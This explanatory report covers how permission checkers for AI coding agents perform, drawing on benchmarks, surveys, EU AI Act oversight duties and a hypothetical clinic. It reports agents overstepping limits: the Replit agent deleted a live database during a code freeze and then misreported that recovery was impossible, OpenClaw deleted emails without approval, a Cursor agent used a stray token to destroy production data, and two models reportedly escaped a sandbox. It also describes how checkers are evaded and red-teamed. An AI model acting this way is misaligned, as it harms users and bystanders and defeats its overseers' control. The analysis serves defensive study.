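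*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks built around this difficulty. The tasks ask a coding agent to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or old branches of code. Some requests name a single target, while others are vague and cover many. Each task has an answer key listing the targets the agent may touch.

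In April, Ji and colleagues ran the tasks in Claude Code's auto mode. Of 142 actions that went beyond the answer key, 115 went ahead, a miss rate of 81%. Some of these were file edits inside the project, which the checker does not review. That exemption assumes that someone can safely review the edits later, which was not true in this benchmark because the project folders held files that stood in for live systems. Among the actions it did review, the checker missed 64 of the 91 that went beyond the answer key (70%) and wrongly blocked 22 of the 69 that did not (32%). Agents completed 32.8% of tasks safely with the checker and 29.7% without it.

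Ji and colleagues stress that these figures do not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic measured overreach that occurred in ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A language model labelled the actions, though a person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with 44 of its labels.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, investigated why checkers fail on these tasks. They ran the 128 tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and labelled the actions mechanically from the answer key. They then resubmitted the recorded actions to the same checkers, without carrying them out, so that they could change one thing at a time while keeping the actions the same.

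Adding one sentence that stated the scope of the request made the most difference. For a task about deleting old files, the sentence might allow the agent to delete only files in the development area that belong to a user called Alex and to one named component. It gave conditions instead of listing the permitted files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *During the original tasks* | | | |
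| Out-of-scope actions approved | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Authorised actions blocked | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| *Same actions, submitted again* | | | |
| Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Authorised actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
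| Authorised actions blocked, scope stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

With the original requests, the checkers barely distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample this small. Its decisions also varied between rounds, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions.

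For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that put them out of scope appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. The checker had no way to look up the rule, so it is a little harsh to call these errors of judgement. But Anthropic's design treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a checker that cannot tell whether a deletion is authorised should block it. Claude Code's checker did not always do so, and it also blocked more than a third of the legitimate actions.

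### Stronger models and more information

To test whether a stronger model would better understand what the user meant, Yang and colleagues sent the recorded requests to one from each company. Misses rose slightly for Codex, from 77 to 82 of 84, and for Qwen Code, from 25 to 26 of 35. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats refusals as blocks. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

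The researchers also tested nine models, in ten settings in all, on the same actions using a common procedure. The share of out-of-scope actions missed ranged from 29% to 87%. The setting that best separated out-of-scope actions from authorised ones still missed 29% of the former and blocked 30% of the latter.

Adding information alone did not lower the overall miss rate either. Under the common procedure, the rate was 58% with the usual inputs, 62% with the tools' results added, and 59% with each target's owner and status added as well. A checker can identify deleting Priya's file as wrong only if it has both the file's owner and the fact that the request covered only Alex's files.

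Once the request stated the scope, the miss rate fell to 9%. Adding the tools' results reduced it to 2%, and adding owner and status reduced it to 1%. The results made the most difference for cancelling jobs, where a command often contains only a number. With the scope stated, the checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without the results and 4% with them.

This is a problem for Anthropic's design, which withholds tool results to protect the checker from planted instructions. A solution might be to give the checker a few facts from a source that outsiders cannot write to. For example, the clinic's records system could supply the owner and date of each draft without passing on any text from a scanned letter. Yang and colleagues did not test this against attackers.

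Some errors persisted even when the checker was given the rule. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. Approving actions on those grounds is defensible for a programmer's test files but would be a bad policy for patients' records, because the clinic's promise covers small breaches too.

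### Why the checker does well on one test and badly on another

These are the results for Claude Code's checker side by side. Anthropic's March test also included 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the organisation.

| Test | Unauthorised or dangerous actions | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to send data out, March | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4% (ordinary work) |
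| Clearly dangerous commands, August | 1,053 | 11% | Not given |
| Real overreach at Anthropic, March | 52 | 17% | 0.4% (ordinary work) |
| Vague requests, original wording, Yang and colleagues | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| Vague requests, reviewed actions only, Ji and colleagues | 91 | 70% | 32% |

A command that wipes a live database is dangerous almost regardless of what the user requested, so a model that understands commands can recognise the danger from the text. But whether the assistant may delete a particular draft depends on an instruction that Dr Osei may never have given. The 89% catch rate measures how well a model recognises dangerous commands, while the tests with vague requests mostly measure what happens when a rule is missing.

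A checker's overall miss rate therefore depends on the mix of harmful actions it has to catch. If half of an agent's harmful actions were plainly dangerous and half were out of scope in this less visible way, a checker that missed 11% of the first kind and 54% of the second would miss about a third overall. Nobody has published the real mix. At the clinic, harmful actions would probably be of the second kind more often, because an assistant with narrow permissions can do few plainly dangerous things.

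Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the added sentence, no agent attempted an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks ending in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often failed for unrelated reasons.

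However, Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the answer key, so every statement was complete and correct. Busy people will write worse ones, and Yan's participants often approved overreach even after setting their own rules. The clinic could write the standing limits once, such as a rule that an instruction about drafts covers only the speaker's own drafts. Doctors would then state only the exceptions.

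The agent could also ask the doctor, "Only your own drafts, or everyone's?" That takes a few seconds to answer and is a far better question than whether to approve a command containing fourteen reference numbers. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is unclear, though they did not measure how often an agent would need to. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. That suits a programmer who is away, but it discourages the one kind of interruption that these results support well.

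### Trying a command before approving it

A command's text does not always reveal what it will do. A programmer might type "make clean" to remove temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, and may include the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) proposes running each command before deciding on it, using a system called Caper.

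1. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment, which has no connection to the internet.
2. It runs the command there and records which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and which outside addresses it tried to contact.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, typically under one kilobyte.
4. A separate model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

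The most informative test used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking request runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task was paired with another that had the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a checker that reads only the text cannot tell them apart.

| What the approving model received | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | – |
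| The conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them in a preview, but the model also blocked most of the harmless commands paired with the harmful ones. Observing the effects eliminated nearly all of those false blocks. The preview added about half a second to each approved command.

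Of the same tasks, 62.7% ended in harm under Claude Code's auto mode, and 6.9% did when Caper replaced its checker. The gap was smaller on SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks by other researchers, at 14.8% and 10.0%. SABER is the fairer comparison because Wu and colleagues designed the twin tasks to expose the weakness that Caper addresses. They also ran Claude Code's checker on an OpenAI model rather than Anthropic's own, so the comparison tests Anthropic's rules and procedure more than the product people use. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts to the preview.

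Previews work only for effects that stay inside the copy. The clinic could rehearse deleting fourteen drafts and see that three belong to another doctor, but it could not rehearse sending a letter, so letters would still need the approval queue. A preview also would not provide the missing rule, so someone would still have to decide whether Dr Osei's request covered the other doctor's drafts.

### One company's agent, checker and test

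Anthropic supplies the agent, the checker and much of the evidence that the checker works. Several different problems could follow from this.

The agent and the checker may make the same mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen Code used the same model for both jobs, and Claude Code used two models from one family. If both interpret "old drafts" too broadly, the checker will approve the agent's error. Hiding the agent's explanations stops it from persuading the checker but does not remove a misunderstanding they share. The experiments do not isolate this effect, because each product's agent and checker came from the same company. They do suggest that using a competitor's checker would not be enough, since all nine models missed many out-of-scope actions until someone stated the scope.

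Another problem is that a company chooses which tests to run and how to describe them. Before the August results came out, Cat Wu of Anthropic told an audience that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer", according to Willison. Wu may already have seen the data, but outsiders could not yet examine it.

Anthropic brought in outside testers for part of the work, with mixed value. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the checker, let Anthropic strengthen it, and then tried new attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic could not prepare for the second set, the drop is fairly good evidence that the improvement was real.

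Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is little evidence of the checker's effectiveness, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks switched off. The same test was more informative about OpenAI's checker, which reduced successful attacks on one model in Codex from 19% to 5.8%.

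Independent researchers have reached less favourable results, though they have to work from outside. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) measured how much unnecessary access five defences leave open. It tested each defence on thousands of tool calls that a task did not need, such as paying an unknown account, and gave more weight to the more harmful calls. Claude Code's checker allowed 30% of the weighted total. The other four allowed between 8% and 13%, depending on the defence and the model it used. A plain list of permitted tools, with no limits on how the agent used them, would have allowed 36%.

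The checker's advantage was that it interfered little with ordinary tasks. It reduced the share completed by 3.4 percentage points, while one of the stricter systems reduced it by 35 points or more. Anthropic has not released the checker's source code, so Sharma and colleagues instructed the agent to propose each call and then record what happened. The agent did not always comply, so the checker was tested on slightly fewer calls than the other systems. Even so, the result supports using a checker in addition to narrow credentials and fixed rules, not in place of them.

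Outsiders also cannot be sure which rules they are testing. Claude Code can print its built-in rules, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the rules may differ when the check runs on Anthropic's servers, and no command prints the server rules. The checker may also change over time, so the results of a test in April may no longer apply in December.

An organisation can still test a checker on its own work before relying on it. The clinic could give the checker the same faulty letters that it plants in its doctors' queues, along with requests such as "clear out the old drafts" for which the right answer is known. It could also include plenty of harmless actions, to measure how often the checker blocks those as well as how often it misses errors. If the checker caught wrong recipients more reliably than the doctors did, the clinic could let it reject those letters before a doctor sees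 them, which would give the doctor more time to look for a missing allergy.

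## What happens to these controls under deadlines, convenience and scale?

The clinic's approval queue, narrow logins and permission checks protect patients only while staff leave them in place. Suppose the clinic's manager grants these exceptions over one busy winter.

| Exception | Reason | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant may open any patient's record | Patients phone with questions between appointments | The appointment rule |
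| Referrals to cardiology go out without approval | Dr Osei approved the last 200 without a change | A doctor's check for missing allergies |
| Other letters go out after 24 hours if nobody has reviewed them | The only doctor on duty was ill | The hold when an approver is absent |
| The assistant may save files to a folder shared with the hospital | Some scans are too large to email | The limit on outside connections |

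Each exception has a sound reason, but after the fourth, an instruction planted in a scanned letter could make the assistant copy any patient's record into a folder that people outside the clinic can open. The manager never considered that combination. Adding a permission to an agent that already has ten creates ten new pairs of permissions, and the person granting it usually thinks about only one of them.

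### Why skipping a prompt can make sense

According to Anthropic, permission prompts require programmers to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each request. A programmer may also lose their train of thought. If that adds a minute to one request in five, the average request takes 20 seconds.

| Requests a day | Reading and deciding | Lost concentration | Total |
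|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 100 | 13 minutes | 20 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 300 | 40 minutes | 60 minutes | 100 minutes |

The programmer loses this time every day, whereas the harm that the prompts prevent is rare. Let *p* be the chance that a request is dangerous, *c* the chance that the user catches it, *L* the loss it would cause and *k* the cost of dealing with the request. Asking is worthwhile if

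*pcL* > *k*

Suppose an hour of the programmer's time costs $60, so *k* is about 33 cents. If one request in 20,000 would cause a loss of $50,000, and the programmer catches half of such requests, the average prompt prevents $1.25 of harm, almost four times its cost.

But the programmer may bear only a tenth of the loss, with the rest falling on the employer and its customers. The prompt is then worth 12.5 cents to the programmer, who has to answer it, so it makes sense for them to turn it off even though that is bad for everyone else.

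Inattention weakens the case for the prompt further. If the programmer catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the prompt prevents 34 cents of harm and costs 33, so even the employer gains almost nothing. This is a good reason to ask less often and about things that matter more, but people under deadline pressure can easily use it to justify removing the prompts altogether.

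Experience also misleads people. In an invented example, a programmer gets 100 requests a day, and a dangerous one comes up about once in 200 working days. A programmer who turned the prompts off would have about a 78% chance of going 50 working days without a dangerous request, and might reasonably conclude that the prompts had been pointless. A company with 1,000 such programmers should expect five dangerous requests a day. When harm is rare and the number of users is large, the company will see a risk that its individual programmers don't.

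### How many people turn the checks off

In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, according to Anthropic. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a standing rule that let some shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system) run without asking for permission. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

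Many of the standing rules were extremely broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing any program in a language such as Python. It considers the two essentially equivalent in practice, since a Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. The share of active users with a rule that permitted almost anything was about 48% in the first case and about 24% in the second.

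These figures measure exposure rather than harm. A programmer who bypasses the checks inside a sandbox with no valuable data takes little risk, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions were like that. The figure of a quarter also counts sessions, and a few heavy users could account for many of them, so the share of users may be different. Anthropic published the figures to support making its own checker the default, though it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how often customers disable its product's safeguards.

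A broad rule is also quicker to write than a good one. Allowing all of Python takes one line, while listing the twelve commands a project needs takes thought. In Yan's experiment, writing rules in advance did not reliably save time once setup time was counted. A broad rule can also stay in place after the reason for it has gone. Auto mode only suspends such rules, so they take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

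### Why permissions grow

If the clinic's assistant lacks a permission it needs, a doctor will complain within minutes, but nobody notices an unnecessary permission until something goes wrong. Permissions therefore tend to accumulate even when everyone is careful.

Human workers' access gives some idea of how these controls hold up in practice. Oso, which sells software for managing agents' permissions, and Cyera Research studied 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers. SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* reports that 96% of the permissions went unused over 90 days. Workers touched only 9% of the sensitive data they could reach, and 31% of workers could modify or delete data. The article adds that companies rarely revoke permissions they granted to unblock a project.

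Some of those unused permissions are legitimate. An accountant may need certain files once a year, and a doctor may need others only in an emergency. The figure matters for AI because many organisations give an agent a copy of a person's permissions. An employee does no harm with files they never open, but an agent with the same access might open any of them if a task or a planted instruction leads it there.

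Organisations often intend to narrow an agent's access later. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says they plan to do it once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes" (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*).

The clinic could make exceptions expire unless someone renews them. If it grants three a month and none expires, it will have 36 after a year and 72 after two. If each lasts two months and staff renew a third of those due to expire, an exception lasts three months on average, and the number levels off at about nine. Staff could start renewing exceptions by reflex, so the person renewing one should have to see how often the assistant used it. The clinic would need a reminder well before the expiry date for permissions that protect patients in an emergency.

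### What organisations say about their own controls

Zorz's article reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, names Illumio as the company behind the survey and says the respondents came from 10 markets. Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits if readers worry about excess access.

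In the survey, 70% said that AI now takes decisions and actions that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. An organisation that lets AI close routine support tickets would count, as would one that lets it move money, so the 70% may include organisations that still require sign-off for other actions. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, though an organisation that logs nearly everything might truthfully say no. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 21% had handed over decisions without being able to audit every action (70% + 51% − 100%).

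Another survey shows a similar difference between general confidence and specific practice. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, questioned 202 decision-makers at organisations that had at least 1,000 employees and were using or considering AI agents. Cequence, which sells protection for such agents, sponsored the survey.

| Survey | General question | Specific question |
|---|---|---|
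| Illumio | 84% claim visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| EMA for Cequence | 94% are confident that their agents have no more access than they need | 33% give agents least-privilege access |

The answers to the specific questions are probably more accurate, because respondents could check the facts. In the same EMA survey, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. TechInformed reports that this included 36% who described a near miss and 29% who reported measurable effects on the organisation.

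ISACA is a professional association for people who audit and manage IT systems, and it doesn't sell agent security software. In its 2026 poll, 36% of respondents said people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen, and another 26% said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards. One in five didn't know how people oversee AI decisions at their organisation.

Deadlines help to explain these answers. Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) found that 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. Delinea, which sells access controls, reports that 90% of organisations press their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI. In Illumio's survey, 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Although 69% of its respondents thought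 limiting AI's access mattered more than predicting every threat, only 25% named an explicit definition of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, and this option ranked last.

Controls can also tighten again. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, compares two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were building towards doing so, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%. The August survey had only 140 respondents, and both samples were self-selected, so differences in who responded may explain some of the change. However, among people who make the final purchasing decisions, the share allowing or building towards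 changes without human review fell further, from 88% to 61%, which suggests that a different mix of respondents doesn't explain all of it.

In the same survey, 61% of the organisations that test AI systems before release had seen at least one system pass its tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed. Such failures may have made organisations more careful, but Plumb cautions that the data don't establish the reason.

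### The deleted database at Replit

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

The missing layer was a boundary between testing and live data. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent had direct access to the live database during development, and the team had never imagined that the preview and live versions would share a database. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. No software enforced the freeze, which consisted of instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters.

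According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it manually. The agent also produced an apology that described panicking. This explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion because it is more text from the same model. A log of the agent's commands would be much better evidence.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced separate databases for development and live use, better ways to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which users can plan without risking their code. According to Replit's current documentation, the editor keeps working on the development database after a user publishes an application, so later changes there don't directly modify live data. SaaStr welcomed these measures but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

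### The safety researcher's inbox

The researcher in Yan's example was Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta. In February 2026 Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. It deleted hundreds without waiting. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer it was working on, according to posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

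The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue thinks the real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the conversation to keep the agent running, and that the instruction to wait was lost in the process. If so, the approval step existed only as a sentence that the software could remove from the model's working text.

The agent needed to read mail to make suggestions, but it did not need to delete any. A read-only login would have kept the messages safe even after the instruction disappeared. Yue also had no way to stop the agent remotely.

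Afterwards, the agent reported saving a rule in its memory that it must show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. This rule is another instruction, although storing it in permanent memory may make it less likely to be lost when the software compresses a conversation. Windows Central mentions no change to OpenClaw's permissions. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", and Fortune (2026) noted how much attention it drew to her, given that her job is AI safety. Evidently, even experts can trust an arrangement too much because it has worked so far.

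### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential failed to match. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the service. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database along with the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume.

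Several layers of protection were missing. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage. Crane says that Railway didn't warn him about this. Railway's website kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but any program, including the agent, could bypass this delay by sending the request directly to Railway. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that customers' automated scripts had long relied on such requests running immediately.

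Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's own rules were both instructions to the agent. One rule, which the agent quoted afterwards, banned destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. It didn't mention databases, so an agent could have followed it literally and still deleted the volume. Crane concludes that rules in a prompt are advisory, and that enforcement has to come from the services that carry out the action.

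Much of the harm fell on people who had never chosen to use the agent. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the change as protection against a runaway script or an overeager agent. According to Tom's Hardware, the company also said it would reassess how narrowly customers can limit their tokens. The delay is probably the better safeguard against mistakes that nobody anticipates, because it works even if the token is too powerful and the agent ignores every rule. But it doesn't prevent an agent from reading or copying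 data, and only narrower tokens would help with that.

Barriers outside the model can also fail. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (TechTarget, *When AI agents go rogue*, 2026).

### Do strict controls push people towards unapproved tools?

A manager might reply that tighter controls would make matters worse. If the clinic's AI assistant asks for approval too often, a tired doctor may paste a patient's record into a chatbot on a personal phone, where the clinic can't set permissions, keep a log or oversee what happens.

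The claim is plausible. Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto, a payroll software company, to bypass the checks. In *The State of the Agent*, a survey by another security company, Rubrik Zero Labs, 81% of respondents said that agents currently take more time to audit and monitor than they save. People in that position have a reason to look for something quicker.

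Unapproved tools are also common. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, found that 54% of respondents reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. SecureWorld's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* describes research by AvePoint, a data-governance company, in which nearly nine in ten companies had delayed AI projects by an average of almost six months because of security and governance concerns. AvePoint also says that companies are losing sight of the unsanctioned tools their employees use. But neither survey shows that strict rules cause unapproved use. To test that, researchers would need to compare unapproved use at strict and relaxed organisations, or before and after a change in the rules.

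The clinic can at least work out how much displacement would matter. Suppose strict controls stop 90% of harmful actions, looser ones stop 70%, and an unapproved chatbot has no controls at all. If a share *u* of the work moves to the chatbot under the strict rules, they do worse overall when

0.9 × (1 − *u*) < 0.7

This happens once *u* exceeds about 22%. Below that share, the strict controls still prevent more harm. The clinic therefore needs to estimate how much work has moved. An anonymous staff survey would probably reveal more than a threat of discipline, which gives people a reason to hide what they use.

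The objection is strongest against controls that require attention for every action. A login limited to one patient's record adds no time to the doctor's work if the software sets it up from the referral. A 48-hour delay on permanent deletion barely inconveniences a doctor. The clinic can introduce both without giving anyone much reason to turn to a phone, then drop the prompts about opening records and saving drafts.

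Approving outgoing letters takes time, and the clinic can't replace approval with an undo button. At two minutes a letter, Dr Osei's half-hour for approvals is enough for 15 a day. If there is a sixteenth, the clinic should find another doctor to review it or hold it until the next day. If the referral is urgent, someone has to make time for it that day.

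## What does the law require, and what does it leave untested?

The clinic made its promises voluntarily, and its manager can relax most of the controls behind them when the winter gets busy. Legal duties are harder to relax. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act of 2024 will require automatic logs and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act places duties on providers, which develop and sell a system (here, the company that sold the clinic its assistant), and on deployers, which use it (here, the clinic). An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already limits the decisions software may make about people by itself.

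Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement in some AI decisions, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), but their rules are less specific than the AI Act's.

### Are the clinic's systems high-risk?

Suppose the clinic is in an EU country and uses one AI system to draft letters and another to decide requests for urgent appointments from a severity score. The Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, so it could treat these two differently.

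A system can be high-risk because of its link to a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must be of a kind that requires assessment by an outside body. Software that only adds convenience can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. For example, an AI system that saves gas in a household boiler has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

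The letter-drafting system is similar, because its purpose is convenience but a missing allergy could injure a patient. That risk affects its classification only if the system belongs to a regulated product. It may well be high-risk if it is part of a records system that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment, but it probably isn't if the clinic uses it as an ordinary writing tool.

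A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The list, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". *Essential Services*, the European Commission's page of examples, classifies software that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if it makes no diagnosis, along with software that allocates limited hours of home care. The clinic's appointment system resembles both, although it's uncertain whether an urgent appointment at an ordinary clinic counts as emergency care. The discussion from here on assumes that the appointment system is high-risk under this list and that the letter-drafting system is not high-risk. Under that assumption, the rules on high-risk systems don't support the clinic's promise that a clinician approves every letter.

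Some systems with a listed use are exempt because they do only a narrow task. The Commission's examples include software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. It is exempt because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But the exemption removes the duty to design the system for effective oversight. If the official reads only the summary, as the underwriter did in Kurady and colleagues' example, the reason for the exemption no longer holds, yet the Act's oversight rules still don't apply. The provider must document why it considers the system exempt before selling it, so an authority can ask to see the reasoning.

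### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them. It explains that technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities.

| Systems | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
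| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

In December 2026, neither the clinic nor its supplier has to meet the Act's logging and oversight rules for the appointment system. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls the extension the most significant change for most businesses.

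Some systems may be exempt for longer. If the supplier starts selling the appointment system in November 2027, the new duties will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after they begin. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a private clinic that buys one in 2029 could use it without the logs and oversight that a newly designed competitor must provide.

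AI suppliers update their products often, so many of these exemptions may end quickly. However, the recital that explains the exemption gives no examples of a significant change. Replacing the underlying language model ought to count, since a new model can make different mistakes, but a supplier might argue that the design is the same.

The AI literacy duty in the amended Article 4 already applies to both of the clinic's systems. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The original version required organisations to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy, a requirement the amending regulation describes as a burden, particularly for smaller firms. Even a strict training rule might not have improved oversight much, since faulty recommendations in the Pakistani trial misled physicians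 who had completed 20 hours of AI training.

### What the logs must contain

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after it goes on sale and while deployers use it.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

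No such list exists for the appointment system. Its supplier could record the score and outcome of each request but leave out which nurse reviewed a refusal and what the nurse could see. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require that information, though an inspector might argue that nobody can monitor the system properly without it. The article also doesn't mention hash chains, outside copies or any other way to detect altered and missing entries. The Act's separate cybersecurity requirements may cover some of this.

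Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 19, as reproduced by activemind.legal, sets the same minimum for providers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period. The period must also suit the system's purpose, which may mean keeping logs for longer. If a patient complains in the eighth month after being refused an appointment, a clinic that kept its logs for only six months may have nothing left to examine. It would also struggle to tell whether a gap between two groups had lasted for three consecutive quarters.

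A retention policy doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the particular AI systems involved. The clinic can test retrieval in a few minutes by asking a staff member to find a named patient's entry from five months ago.

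### What human oversight must make possible

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take.

Article 14 also lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The second and third columns of this table apply them to a nurse who reviews the appointment system's refusals.

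| What the overseer must be able to do | What the supplier might provide | What this leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | A guide to the severity score and a chart of daily refusals | Whether the nurse would notice a fault |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A warning on the review screen | Whether the nurse resists the bias |
| Interpret the output correctly | The main reasons for each score | Whether the nurse can spot a bad reason |
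| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A button that grants the appointment | Whether the nurse presses it when the system is wrong |
| Interrupt the system safely | A switch that sends all requests to reception | Whether reception could handle them |

The requirement in the second row is much weaker than it may seem, because the nurse can be fully aware of automation bias and still approve a wrong refusal.

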